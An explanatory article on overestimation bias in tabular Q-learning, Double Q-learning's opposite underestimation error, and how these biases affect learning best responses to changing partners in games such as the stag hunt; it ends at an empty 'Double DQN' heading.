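# Overestimation bias in Q-learning and its effect on finding best responses to changing agents

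## Q-learning and the problem of learning among other learners

Chris Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989 as a method of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Q-learning tends to overestimate the value of actions because it takes the largest of several noisy estimates as the value of the best action. Researchers usually try to remove this bias, for example with Double Q-learning, a variant that keeps two sets of estimates. But the usual argument for removing it assumes that the agent is alone in an environment that doesn't change. When opponents or partners are learning too, an action that the agent tried and abandoned may later become the right one, and an agent with inflated estimates might return to it sooner. The question is whether overestimation can help an agent that learns among other learners.

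### How Q-learning works

At each step, the agent observes its current state s and picks an action a. The environment returns a numerical reward r and moves to a new state s′. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total discounted reward. Discounting multiplies a reward k steps away by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now counts as 0.81.

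The Q-value Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. An agent with correct Q-values needs no model of its environment, since it can act optimally by taking the action with the highest value. In the simplest form of the method, the tabular form, the agent stores one number for every pair of state and action. After each step it corrects one of them:

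Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

The target is r + γ max_b Q(s′, b), and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old value moves towards it. The maximum is over all actions b available in the new state s′. In *Q-Learning*, Watkins and Dayan (1992) describe this maximum as "the best the agent thinks it can do" from that state.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses a corridor of three cells as a running example. A step left or right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. The agent earns 1 for entering the right-hand cell and nothing for any other move, with γ = 0.9. The true value of going right is 0.976 from the middle cell and 0.857 from the left one. Suppose that partway through learning, the agent's estimates in the left cell are 0.50 for going right and 0.40 for going left, and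 its estimates in the middle cell are 0.90 for right and 0.60 for left. It goes right from the left cell, reaches the middle and earns nothing. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81. With α = 0.1, the estimate for going right from the left cell moves a tenth of the way from 0.50 to 0.81 and becomes 0.531.

If the step had failed, the agent would still be in the left cell, where its best estimate is 0.50. The target would have been 0.45, and the estimate would have fallen to 0.495. The same action in the same state can therefore produce different targets, which makes the estimates in the table noisy. The next update takes the maximum of these estimates, which introduces the upward error.

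Some tasks, such as a simple game that the same players repeat, have only one state, so there is no next state to value. For this case, Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, use a shorter rule, Q(a) ← Q(a) + α [ r − Q(a) ], in which the target is the reward. This rule has no maximum, which affects what an experiment on a repeated game can reveal about the bias of the maximum.

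An update changes only the entry for the action the agent took, so an agent that always took its highest-valued action might never discover that another was better. The common remedy is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value with probability 1 − ε and picks an action at random with probability ε. If ε is 0.1 and there are two actions, the agent takes the lower-valued one about once in twenty steps. Boltzmann exploration instead makes actions with higher Q-values more likely, so the agent tries an action that looks poor less often than one that looks nearly as good as the best.

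### What the convergence proof requires

Watkins and Dayan proved that the entries of the table converge to the true values with probability 1. Their proof assumes bounded rewards, a separate table entry for every state and action, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. For each entry, the learning rates must also add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. A rate of 1/n on the nth trial meets this condition because the steps are large enough in total to move the estimate away from any starting point, but shrink fast enough for the noise to average out. A constant rate of 0.1 does not meet it, because each new target keeps moving the estimate.

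The remaining condition, and the one that matters here, is that the environment must stay fixed. The chances of reaching each next state and the average reward may depend only on the current state and action.

The reason lies in Watkins and Dayan's proof, which uses a card game. Each step of the agent's experience is written on a card, and the cards are stacked in order, with the agent's starting estimates on the bottom card. To play from a given state and action, the player goes down from the top until a card matches, then tosses a coin that lands heads with probability equal to that step's learning rate. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to the state it records, and continues with only the cards below. On tails, the player looks further down for another match. A player who reaches the bottom card collects the starting estimate. Watkins and Dayan show that the Q-table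 at any moment holds exactly the optimal values of this game. As the deck grows, the game comes to resemble the real environment, so its values approach the true ones. This last step requires an environment that is fixed, at least from some point on. After a single change, new cards pile up on top of the old ones, and the table still converges to the values of the new environment, but slowly, because the learning rates have already shrunk. If the changes never stop, the deck keeps mixing cards from different environments, and the proof no longer applies.

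### Best responses to frozen and to changing agents

A best response is a policy that gives an agent the highest possible reward against the policies the other agents are using. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) describes the key challenge of multi-agent learning as learning a best response to agents whose behaviour may change.

If the other agents do not shift, the challenge disappears. Take one other agent, which follows a fixed policy π and plays action b in state s with probability π(b | s). From the learner's side, the chance of moving from s to s′ after its own action a is an ordinary average over what the other might do:

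P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

The same averaging gives the expected reward. Both depend only on s and a, so the learner faces a single-agent problem in which the other agent is part of a fixed environment. Garrido-Merchán proves that the optimal policy of that problem is exactly a best response. Some training methods rely on this directly. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) describes how Policy Space Response Oracles, which build a population of policies by repeatedly adding best responses, normally freeze all other agents while one trains.

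A frozen agent may even have a memory. If it copies the learner's last move, the learner still faces an ordinary problem as long as the state includes that move. If the learner cannot see what the other agent remembers, the problem involves hidden information and is harder.

The stag hunt, a standard two-by-two game, shows what happens when the other agent switches. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. A stag takes two hunters, while either can catch a hare alone. The table gives the learner's payoffs in Garrido-Merchán's version:

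| Learner's choice | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4 | 1 |
| Hare | 3 | 3 |

If the partner hunts hare, the best response is hare, which gives a reward of 3 rather than 1. If the partner switches to stag, the best response becomes stag, which gives 4 rather than 3. If the partner randomises and hunts stag with probability p, stag has an expected reward of 1 + 3p and hare still gives 3, so the best response changes at p = 2/3. Both choices are best responses at that point. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) notes that a best response need not be unique.

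The conditions that guarantee Q-learning converges in a fixed environment also make it slow to respond when a partner changes strategy. Suppose a Q-learner has settled on hare, with Q-values of 3 for hare and 1 for stag, when its partner switches permanently to stag. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, stag needs 11 trials at a payoff of 4 before its value passes 3. If ε = 0.1, the learner tries stag about once in twenty rounds, so this takes about 220 rounds. The 1/n learning rate, which the convergence theorem allows, gives old and new experience equal weight. If the stag value of 1 is the average of 100 earlier trials, the learner needs more than 200 trials at the new payoff before that value passes 3, which takes about 4,000 rounds.

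While the learner keeps hunting hare, a partner that hunts stag usually earns 1 when it could earn 3 by hunting hare. If the partner is also learning, it may therefore return to hare before the learner switches to stag.

### Why the guarantee fails when everyone learns

Claus and Boutilier used the term independent learner for an agent that applies Q-learning to its own actions and rewards and ignores what the other agents do, in effect treating them as part of its environment. This environment is non-stationary, meaning that it changes over time as the other agents change their behaviour. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that an agent's expected return changes even if its own policy stays fixed, because the others have updated theirs.

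A deeper problem than drift is that the current state may no longer contain everything relevant to the future. In the stag hunt, whether a learning partner hunts the stag tomorrow depends on how often the agent joined it in the past. That history is stored in the partner's Q-values, which the agent cannot see, and is not recorded in the agent's own state. *The world of Independent learners is not Markovian* sets out formal conditions under which this happens. The agent also partly causes the changes it is trying to follow.

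Independent learners can still succeed without a guarantee, but their record is mixed. Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor (2018), in *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that they scale well and often do well in practice. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that they are often seen to converge when all agents share one reward, since the reward then consistently favours actions that are good for everyone. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2003 experiment by Hu and Wellman on a small grid game, in which independent Q-learning converged in 20% of trials. Nash-Q, a variant that values the next state by solving for an equilibrium of the game at that state, converged in all of them.

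Some of the theory for stationary environments still applies when the other learners happen to act consistently for long enough. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) relies on the fact that two players who each explore with probability ε will sometimes behave for K consecutive rounds as if they were following a fixed pair of strategies. During such a stretch, each faces a stationary environment and can learn its best response if K is large enough. The probability of a given stretch is at least ε²ᴷ. For ε = 0.1 and K = 10, this lower bound is 10⁻²⁰, so the argument establishes that the agents will eventually learn their best responses, but not that they will do so in a practical amount of time.

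### Equilibrium and the kinds of game

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which every policy is a best response to the rest. No agent can gain by changing its policy alone, so once the agents settle on an equilibrium, their best responses stop changing. In the stag hunt, the two equilibria without randomisation are both hunters hunting stag and both hunting hare. Each hunter receives 3 in the hare equilibrium instead of 4, but neither can do better by switching to stag alone. An agent can therefore find its best response and still receive less than it would in another equilibrium.

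The other agents' rewards affect how their behavior changes. In a team game, all agents receive the same reward. Claus and Boutilier argue that independent learners in repeated team games will settle on an equilibrium if they reduce exploration suitably over time, but not necessarily on the best one, and that this can be very slow. In a zero-sum game, one agent's gain is the other's loss, so a successful best response gives the opponent a reason to change. In matching pennies, the smallest example, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal odds. A greedy Q-learner always prefers one side of the coin, so it cannot represent that solution, and two such learners keep cycling through the choices as each responds to the other.

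Mixed-motive games, which game theorists call general-sum, fall between fully cooperative and zero-sum games. The stag hunt is one, since the hunters' payoffs differ when their choices do. Another is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Because defecting is always the best response in a single round, an agent has no changing best response to track. Retrying abandoned actions can therefore only help in games more like the stag hunt, where the best action depends on what the other agents do.

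### Four reasons why a value may be too high

Overestimation means that a Q-value is above the true value, whatever the cause. Maximisation bias is the upward error from using the largest of several noisy estimates as the estimate of the largest true value. Optimistic initial values are starting Q-values that the designer sets above anything attainable, so that untried actions look attractive. Optimistic updating gives good outcomes more weight than bad ones, on the assumption that the bad ones came from partners' mistakes. An exploration bonus raises the value of rarely tried actions and shrinks as the agent tries them. In UCB1, a rule for choosing among slot machines that the 2017 survey by Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describes, the bonus is √(2 ln t / n) for a machine played n times in t rounds.

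Maximisation bias is an unintended effect of the algorithm, and its size depends on where the noise happens to be. Designers add the other three deliberately and can target them at the actions they want the agent to try. An experiment in which a deliberate bonus helps a team coordinate is therefore weak evidence that maximisation bias would help too.

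## How taking a maximum produces overestimation

Maximisation bias arises even when each separate estimate is correct on average. Let Q̂(a) be the agent's noisy estimate of the value of action a, and let E stand for the average over many repetitions of the same learning process. Then

E[ max_a Q̂(a) ] ≥ max_a E[ Q̂(a) ]

The right-hand side is the true value of the best action, which the agent needs for its target. The left-hand side is the average of the largest estimate, which the agent uses instead. The inequality holds because, in any repetition, the largest estimate is at least as large as the estimate for the action that is truly best. Averaging preserves this, so the average of the largest estimate is at least the true value of the best action. The two sides are equal only if the best action has the highest estimate in every repetition.

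*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) relates the bias to the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's worth tends to win it and pay too much.

Two small cases show the effect. In both, the value estimates for actions A and B are each wrong by +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the two errors are independent. In the first case, both actions have a true value of 0. In the second, A has a true value of 0 and B has a true value of 1.

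| Error for A | Error for B | Largest estimate if both are worth 0 | Largest estimate if A is worth 0 and B is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | 1 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 1.25 |

The best action is worth 0 when the actions are equally good and 1 when B is better, so the bias is 0.5 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. When B is better, all the bias comes from the second row, where A's estimate exceeds B's by chance. In the other rows the maximum is B's own estimate, and B's errors cancel out. If B were worth 2 or more, A's estimate could never exceed B's and there would be no bias.

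The error enters the Q-table only through targets that contain a maximum, so the shorter rule for single-state games is free of it.

### How large the bias can be

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the size of the bias for a simple kind of error. They studied agents that replace the table with a function approximator, such as a neural network, which generalises from the states it has seen and so gets many values slightly wrong. They assumed that all m actions in the next state have the same true value, and that the errors are independent and uniformly distributed between −δ and +δ. The target is then too high on average by

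γ δ (m − 1) / (m + 1)

The formula follows from the fact that the largest of m uniform random draws between 0 and 1 averages m/(m + 1). Rescaling the range to −δ to +δ changes this average to δ(m − 1)/(m + 1), which the target multiplies by γ. With δ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bias is 0.3 for two actions and 0.74 for ten.

If the actions differ in value, the formula gives an upper limit on the bias, which can be as low as zero. Thrun and Schwartz expected the bias to be near this limit in navigation tasks, where several movements often lead to similarly good places. They expected it to be close to zero in board games, because few moves are good.

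A lower bound, which van Hasselt, Guez and Silver proved in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2016), makes no assumption about the distribution of the errors or their independence. It also applies to a state in which all m actions have the same true value, V. The errors must add up to zero across the actions, and their mean square, C, must be greater than zero. The largest estimate is then at least

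V + √( C / (m − 1) )

This holds for every such set of estimates, not only on average. With five actions and C = 1, the largest estimate is at least 0.5 too high. It is exactly 0.5 too high when four of the errors are +0.5 and the other is −2. The bound falls as the number of actions grows only because it describes the errors that inflate the maximum least. But with typical errors, the bias rises with the number of actions.

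The theorem holds whatever the source of the errors. To show that random noise is unnecessary, van Hasselt and colleagues used a task in which all ten actions had the same true value in every state. For each action, they fitted a polynomial to the exact values at a slightly different set of states. Between those states, the ten polynomials differed from the true values in different ways, and their maximum was too high almost everywhere.

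Van Hasselt and colleagues also list non-stationarity as a source of error, so their result is relevant to an agent whose estimates go out of date as other agents learn. But outdated estimates may not meet the condition that the errors cancel out. In the stag hunt, a learner that values hare at 3 and stag at 1 is correct while its partner hunts hare. If the partner switches to stag, hunting stag becomes worth 4, but the learner's largest estimate is still 3, which is now too low.

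### How the error reaches earlier states

Q-learning builds each target from its own estimate of the next state's value, which is called bootstrapping. If that estimate is too high, it raises the estimated values of the actions that lead to that state. The error then spreads to earlier states, multiplied by γ at each step, and each of those states can add its own bias.

Thrun and Schwartz analysed overestimation on a fixed path to a goal, where the agent earns 1 on arrival and nothing before. Suppose every maximum along the path is too high by c. If the next action on the path has a value of q, the current one has a value of γ(q + c). Take γ = 0.95 and c = 0.1. The last action has the correct value of 1, because no maximum follows it. The action before it has a value of 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045 instead of 0.95, and the one before that has a value of about 1.088 instead of about 0.90. The values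 rise with distance from the goal, so they no longer guide the agent towards it. In this worst case, the order reverses whenever γ is greater than 1/(1 + c), which is 0.909 here.

On long paths, small errors can make learning fail even if the agent overestimates only at the first step. For a path of 60 steps with five actions in each state, Thrun and Schwartz expected learning to fail at any discount factor if δ exceeded 0.0094. They also simulated a robot that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. With the best function approximator they tried, learning failed completely at a discount factor of 0.98. With a weaker one, Q-values were often too high by 10 or more, although no true value could exceed 1.

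Taking a maximum also pushes tabular Q-values upward. In *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning*, Lee, Hu and He (2021) studied tabular Q-learning with a constant learning rate and with states and actions drawn with fixed probabilities. They showed that if the starting estimates are correct on average, the average of each Q-value never falls below the true value. Their proof compares Q-learning with a hypothetical process that receives the same noise but always uses the estimate for the truly optimal action in the next state. The estimates in that process stay correct on average, and Q-learning's estimates never fall below them because the largest estimate is at least as large as the one for the optimal action.

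Positive errors also spread more easily than negative ones. When an action's value is too low, another action often supplies the maximum and the error goes no further, whereas an action whose value is too high is more likely to supply the maximum and pass its error back. Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, derived separate upper bounds for the two kinds of error and found that the bound for positive errors can shrink more slowly. This doesn't guarantee that positive errors will shrink more slowly in every run, but in Sutton and Barto's example, described below, they did remain larger for longer, averaged over ten runs.

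### When inflation changes a decision

An agent chooses by comparing Q-values, so adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change its choice. Suppose two actions are worth 5 and 4. An agent that estimates them at 7 and 6 still picks the better one, but an agent that estimates them at 5 and 6 picks the worse one, even though only one of its estimates is wrong.

Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that, in practice, the inflation differs between states and actions. Taking a maximum greatly inflates the estimated value of an action that leads to a state with many options whose values are similar and whose estimates are noisy. It doesn't inflate the value of an action that ends the task, because the target for that action contains no maximum.

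This is also why the values on Thrun and Schwartz's path ended up in the wrong order. If the task never ended and every maximum were too high by c, all Q-values would rise by the same amount, γc/(1 − γ), and the policy would not change. But their task ends at the goal, so the last action keeps its correct value while errors accumulate in the values of earlier actions.

### Sutton and Barto's two-state example

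Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto devised a small task in which this uneven inflation leads an agent to the wrong choice. Each episode starts in state A. Going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left also earns 0 but leads to state B, which offers many actions, each ending the episode with a reward drawn from a normal distribution with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1. Going left is therefore worth −0.1 on average, so the agent should always go right.

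All estimates start at 0, the learning rate is 0.1 and there is no discounting. Suppose B has ten actions and the agent has tried each once, so each estimate is a tenth of that action's reward. The largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54. The largest estimate in B therefore averages 0.1 × (1.54 − 0.1), or about 0.14. This becomes the target for going left, which now looks better than going right.

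The agent explores with probability 0.1, so even with correct values it would go left in 5% of episodes. Over 10,000 runs, Q-learning at first went left much more often than right. By the end of the 300 episodes, it still went left about five percentage points more often than exploration alone would cause.

The starting values account for part of the early preference. They are slightly above the true value of −0.1, and the maximum in B cannot fall below 0 while any action there remains untried. But Double Q-learning started from the same values and soon came close to the 5% line. *Analysis of approximate linear programming solution to Markov decision problem* (2025) also reports substantial overestimation by Q-learning in a rerun of the example, where Double Q-learning settled slightly above 5%.

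### The roulette experiment

In Van Hasselt's roulette experiment, the agent also chooses between stopping and continuing, but it has many more actions and the rewards are much noisier. It can place any of 170 different $1 bets or walk away with nothing. Almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average. A bet returns the agent to the same state, and walking away ends the game. The discount factor is 0.95, and each trial updates all 171 actions once.

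After 100,000 trials with a learning rate of 1/n, Q-learning valued every bet between $22.63 and $22.67. With a rate of 1/n^0.8, which shrinks more slowly, the values were between $9.58 and $9.64. The true value of almost every bet is −$0.053, because the best action after betting is to leave. Double Q-learning got close to the true values much sooner.

A $1 bet on a single number pays $36 with probability 1/38. The standard deviation of this payout is about $5.76, more than 100 times the average loss. After a few spins, some bets look very profitable by luck, and Q-learning uses the largest estimate in the target for every bet. Because each bet leads back to the same state, inflated estimates raise the targets, which then raise the estimates further. If the largest estimate stayed just $1 above the average estimate, the average would settle at about $18.

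The learning rate explains why the error remained after so many trials. Once the estimated values of all bets are too high by about the same amount, the update target is too high by 95% of that amount. With a learning rate of 1/n, the update at trial n therefore removes only about 0.05/n of the excess. The excess shrinks roughly in proportion to n^−0.05, so halving it takes about a million times as many trials.

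All the bets ended up with values within a few cents of each other because they share the same next state. But overestimation put every bet far above walking away, which stayed at $0, so an agent acting on these values would gamble forever.

Van Hasselt uses the experiment to distinguish this bias from deliberate optimism. The starting value of $0 was already optimistic, since every bet loses money on average. Q-learning then raised the values of bets it had tried 100,000 times, whereas an exploration bonus would have almost disappeared by then.

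### What makes the bias larger or smaller

For equally good actions with independent, normally distributed errors, the bias is proportional to the standard deviation of the errors, σ. It is 0.56σ with two actions, 1.54σ with ten and 2.51σ with a hundred, so each additional action adds less bias than the one before. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* shows, in simulations with 400,000 sets of estimates for each setting, that the bias falls sharply once the best action is clearly better than the rest.

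The same pattern appears when an agent learns by bootstrapping. In experiments in *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025), overestimation increased with noise in the estimates and decreased as the difference between the actions' rewards grew. For teams, *QSIM* (2026) derives an upper bound on the bias that rises with the number of joint actions, which multiplies with each added agent.

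Random rewards are one source of noise, and van Hasselt notes that random transitions, like the failed steps in the corridor example, have the same effect.

Wagenbach and Sabatelli (2022), in *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning*, measured the effects of the learning rate, the discount factor and reward noise in a three-by-three grid. Each step earned −12 or +10, an average of −1 with equal odds, and the goal earned 5. With a discount factor of 0.95, the true value of the starting state is about 0.36. Q-learning with a decaying learning rate put it at about 14.75. They then changed one thing at a time:

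| Version of Q-learning | Estimated minus true value of the starting state |
|---|---|
| Decaying learning rate, discount factor 0.95 | +14.43 |
| Constant learning rate of 0.05 | +0.095 |
| Discount factor of 0.6 | +1.25 |
| Moving average of rewards in the target | −1.42 |

Averaging the rewards removes much of the noise before it reaches the maximum. A lower discount factor weakens the feedback from one state to another, but it also changes the task, because the agent gives less weight to later rewards. The effect of the discount factor was even larger when Wagenbach and Sabatelli trained a neural network to balance a pole on a cart. With a discount factor of 0.999, the network overestimated the value of the starting state by 1,459, when the true value was about 181. With a factor of 0.97, it overestimated by 3.5. In blackjack, ordinary tabular Q-learning overestimated by only 0.008.

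A constant learning rate did better in the grid than a decaying one because the decaying rates in van Hasselt's experiments start at 1, so the first visit copies a reward of +10 or −12 straight into the table, and later updates correct it slowly. With a constant rate of 0.05, no single reward has that much influence. Decay can still help if the rate starts at a reasonable level. In *An Investigation Into the Effect of the Learning Rate on Overestimation Bias* (2021), Chen, Schomaker and Wiering trained neural networks to find their way through mazes. High learning rates produced overestimation, low ones did not, and a decaying rate reduced it.

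Exploration also affects the bias. An epsilon-greedy agent takes overvalued actions more often than realistically valued ones, so it collects the experience that corrects their values. Van Hasselt notes that this can reduce Q-learning's overestimation. The roulette experiment lacked this correction because it updated every action equally often.

### Whether more data removes the bias

The bias disappears in the limit under the conditions of Watkins and Dayan's convergence theorem. Without bootstrapping, it can shrink fairly quickly. If two equally good actions each have an estimate that averages n independent rewards with standard deviation σ, the bias is 0.56σ/√n, so a hundred times as much data reduces it to a tenth. Bootstrapping can make the decline far slower, as roulette shows.

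With a constant learning rate, the noise never averages out. At a rate of 0.1, the estimate of a random reward with standard deviation σ keeps a standard deviation of about 0.23σ however long the agent learns. The maximum of the estimates for two equally good actions then stays about 0.13σ too high on average.

Zhang and Xie (2024), in *Constant Stepsize Q-learning*, proved that Q-learning with a small constant learning rate has a lasting bias roughly proportional to that rate. This bias includes all causes. Averaging the Q-values over time smooths out their fluctuations but does not remove the bias. Zhang and Xie reduce it by combining estimates from runs with different learning rates. For example, if one run uses twice the rate of another, its bias is about twice as large, so doubling the slower run's estimate and subtracting the faster run's cancels most of the bias. Their formula for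 the bias assumes a single best action in every state, which excludes the ties that make maximisation bias largest.

Function approximators can also have errors that no amount of data removes. Thrun and Schwartz expected overestimation to fade with methods that store every example, but not necessarily with a neural network of fixed size.

Overestimation can also persist because an agent is learning among other learners. If the agent lets its learning rate shrink towards zero, it stops keeping up with their changes. A constant rate avoids this but keeps its estimates noisy, so it continues to overestimate wherever several actions have similar values.

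## Double Q-learning and the opposite error it introduces

Q-learning overestimates action values because it uses the same noisy estimates both to pick the best-looking action in the next state and to value it. Van Hasselt's remedy is the double estimator, which uses two independent sets of estimates, one to choose the action and the other to value it. The second set has errors too, but they don't tend to be high for the same actions that the first set overestimated.

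### The algorithm

Double Q-learning keeps two tables, Q₁ and Q₂. Each step goes as follows.

1. In state s, the agent picks an action a using both tables, for example by epsilon-greedy exploration on their average.
2. It receives the reward r and moves to state s′.
3. It tosses a fair coin to decide which table to update.
4. If the coin selects Q₁, the agent finds the action a* that has the highest value in s′ according to Q₁. It then looks up the value of a* in Q₂ and makes the update

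Q₁(s, a) ← Q₁(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q₂(s′, a*) − Q₁(s, a) ]

5. If the coin selects Q₂, the two tables swap roles.

In the corridor example, suppose the agent has just stepped right from the left cell to the middle one and earned nothing. In the middle cell, Q₁ has 0.90 for going right and 0.60 for going left, while Q₂ has 0.70 and 0.75. If the agent updates Q₁, it selects going right, the best action in Q₁, and takes that action's value from Q₂, which is 0.70. The target is 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.63, whereas Q-learning with Q₁ alone would have used 0.81. With α = 0.1, an old estimate of 0.50 becomes 0.513. The update doesn't use Q₂'s higher value for going left.

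Each table learns from only about half of the agent's steps. Van Hasselt argues that this doesn't waste data, because the agent can use both tables when it acts.

### Why the double estimator does not overestimate

Let q(a) be the true value of action a, and let Q̂₁(a) and Q̂₂(a) be two estimates of it, each correct on average. Let a* be the action with the highest estimate in the first set. Then

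E[ Q̂₂(a*) ] = Σ_a P(a* = a) E[ Q̂₂(a) | a* = a ] = Σ_a P(a* = a) q(a) ≤ max_a q(a)

The first step splits the average according to which action the first set selects. The second step assumes that the errors in the two sets are independent, so knowing that the first set ranked a highest gives no information about the error in Q̂₂(a), and the average of Q̂₂(a) is still q(a). The result is a weighted average of true values with weights that add up to 1, which can't exceed the largest of those values.

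With a single set of estimates, the second step fails, because the winning estimate tends to contain a positive error.

The double estimator is correct on average only if the first set always selects a truly best action. This holds when all actions are equally good, which is also the case in which maximisation bias is largest. When the actions differ and noise sometimes hides the difference, the double estimator is too low on average.

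The earlier example, with action A worth 0, action B worth 1 and errors of +1 or −1, shows the size of the effect. The last column gives the selected action's average value in the second set, which equals the action's true value.

| First set's estimate of A | First set's estimate of B | Action selected | Average value in the second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | B | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | A | 0 |
| −1 | 2 | B | 1 |
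| −1 | 0 | B | 1 |
| Average | | | 0.75 |

The true value of the best action is 1. The single estimator gave 1.25, so here the two methods are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions. The size of each error depends on the gap between the actions. If B is better than A by d, where d is between 0 and 2, selecting an action with the first set gives the wrong one a quarter of the time, and each wrong selection lowers the expected estimate by d. The double estimator is therefore too low by d/4, while the single estimator is too high by (2 − d)/4.

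| How much better B is | Error of the single estimator | Error of the double estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.375 | −0.125 |
| 1 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 | +0.125 | −0.375 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

Q-learning overestimates the value of states that offer many similar actions, whereas double Q-learning underestimates the value of states where one action is best but noise in the estimates can still make another look better. Double Q-learning may well underestimate states where the agent has to match its partner's behaviour, since one action fits that behaviour and the others don't.

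The proof covers a single estimate of a maximum, but in the running algorithm the two tables are not fully independent, because the agent computes each table's targets from the other and chooses its actions using both. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, tested both methods on a task with one state and between 20 and 80 actions, each paying a random reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. All the actions are equally good, so according to the proof Double Q-learning should have no bias. But after 10,000 updates its estimate of the largest value was below zero, and furthest below with 80 actions. Q-learning's estimate was above zero and also got worse with more actions.

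A likely reason double Q-learning underestimates values is that the agent acts on the average of its two tables. If both tables overvalue an action, the average is high, so the agent takes the action and corrects the error. If Q₁ overvalues an action and Q₂ undervalues it, the errors offset each other in the average, so the agent is less likely to take the action and correct them. The action with the highest value in Q₁ is then likely to be one that Q₂ undervalues.

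Li and colleagues propose a compromise in which the agent uses one table to shortlist the K actions with the highest values, then takes the other table's highest value among them. This is Double Q-learning when K = 1, and a plain maximum again when the shortlist includes every action. In the example above, K = 1 gives 0.75 and K = 2 gives 1.25. Problems with more actions allow finer steps between the two extremes. Maxmin Q-learning instead adjusts the bias by changing the number of tables. A neural-network version of Li and colleagues' method scored at least 53% higher than the best competing methods on the Atari game Asterix, but the right K depends on the task.

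### What researchers have proved about convergence

Double Q-learning converges to the true values with probability 1 under nearly the same conditions as Q-learning, as long as the agent updates both tables infinitely often. Van Hasselt's proof rewrites the target for Q₁ as the ordinary Q-learning target plus a correction:

r + γ Q₁(s′, a*) + γ [ Q₂(s′, a*) − Q₁(s′, a*) ]

Without the correction, the existing proof for Q-learning would apply, so it is enough to show that the gap between the tables shrinks to zero. On average, each update moves the gap for one entry towards a number no larger than γ times the largest gap in the table. This requires the coin toss to be independent of the reward and the next state. Since γ is below 1, the gaps shrink to zero, and the difference between Double Q-learning and Q-learning disappears in the limit.

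The theorem doesn't say how long this takes. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Finite-Time Analysis for Double Q-learning*, gave the first bound on the time required. They used a learning rate of 1/t^ω at update t, with ω between 0 and 1, and let each update cover every entry of the selected table. Leaving out logarithms, the number of updates that guarantees, with high probability, estimates within x of the true values grows as

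[ 1 / ((1 − γ)⁶ x²) ]^(1/ω) + [ 1 / (1 − γ) ]^(1/(1 − ω))

For high accuracy, the first term dominates. With ω close to 1, halving the permitted error takes about four times as many updates, and the dependence on x is the same as for Q-learning. For rough accuracy, the guarantee is slightly weaker than Q-learning's when γ is close to 1, which Xiong and colleagues attribute to Double Q-learning's more gradual progress. These are upper limits on the number of updates, so they don't show which method is faster on a given task.

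An agent that has to follow changing partners needs a learning rate that doesn't shrink. *Finite-Time Analysis of Simultaneous Double Q-learning* (2024) gives a bound on the average error of a variant that updates both tables together at a constant rate α. One part of the bound fades with time. The other part remains and is proportional to √α, so quartering the rate halves it. The bound assumes a fixed environment, as all these results do.

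*The Mean-Squared Error of Double Q-Learning* (Weng, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) gives an exact comparison of the long-run errors of Q-learning and Double Q-learning. If Double Q-learning uses twice the learning rate, to make up for updating each table half as often, the average of its two tables has the same mean-squared error in the limit as Q-learning. Either table alone has an error at least as large. If both methods use the same rate, Q-learning improves faster at first but ends with a larger error. The paper therefore recommends using a higher learning rate for Double Q-learning and averaging its two tables.

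The analysis assumes a single optimal policy and covers only the stage after the agent has identified it. By then, the right action has the highest estimated value and maximisation bias has gone. Any advantage of Double Q-learning must therefore come earlier, while the agent may still rank a wrong action highest.

Double Q-learning had such an early advantage on Van Hasselt's three-by-three grid, which Wagenbach and Sabatelli later used. It earned much more reward per step than Q-learning, but after 10,000 steps its estimate of the starting state's value was hardly any closer to the truth than Q-learning's. It earned more because it ranked the actions correctly more often. In preliminary runs, higher discount factors made Q-learning perform worse and had almost no effect on Double Q-learning.

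Double Q-learning removes accidental overestimation, but Van Hasselt also points out that a designer can still make it deliberately optimistic by giving it high starting values to encourage exploration.

### Double DQN

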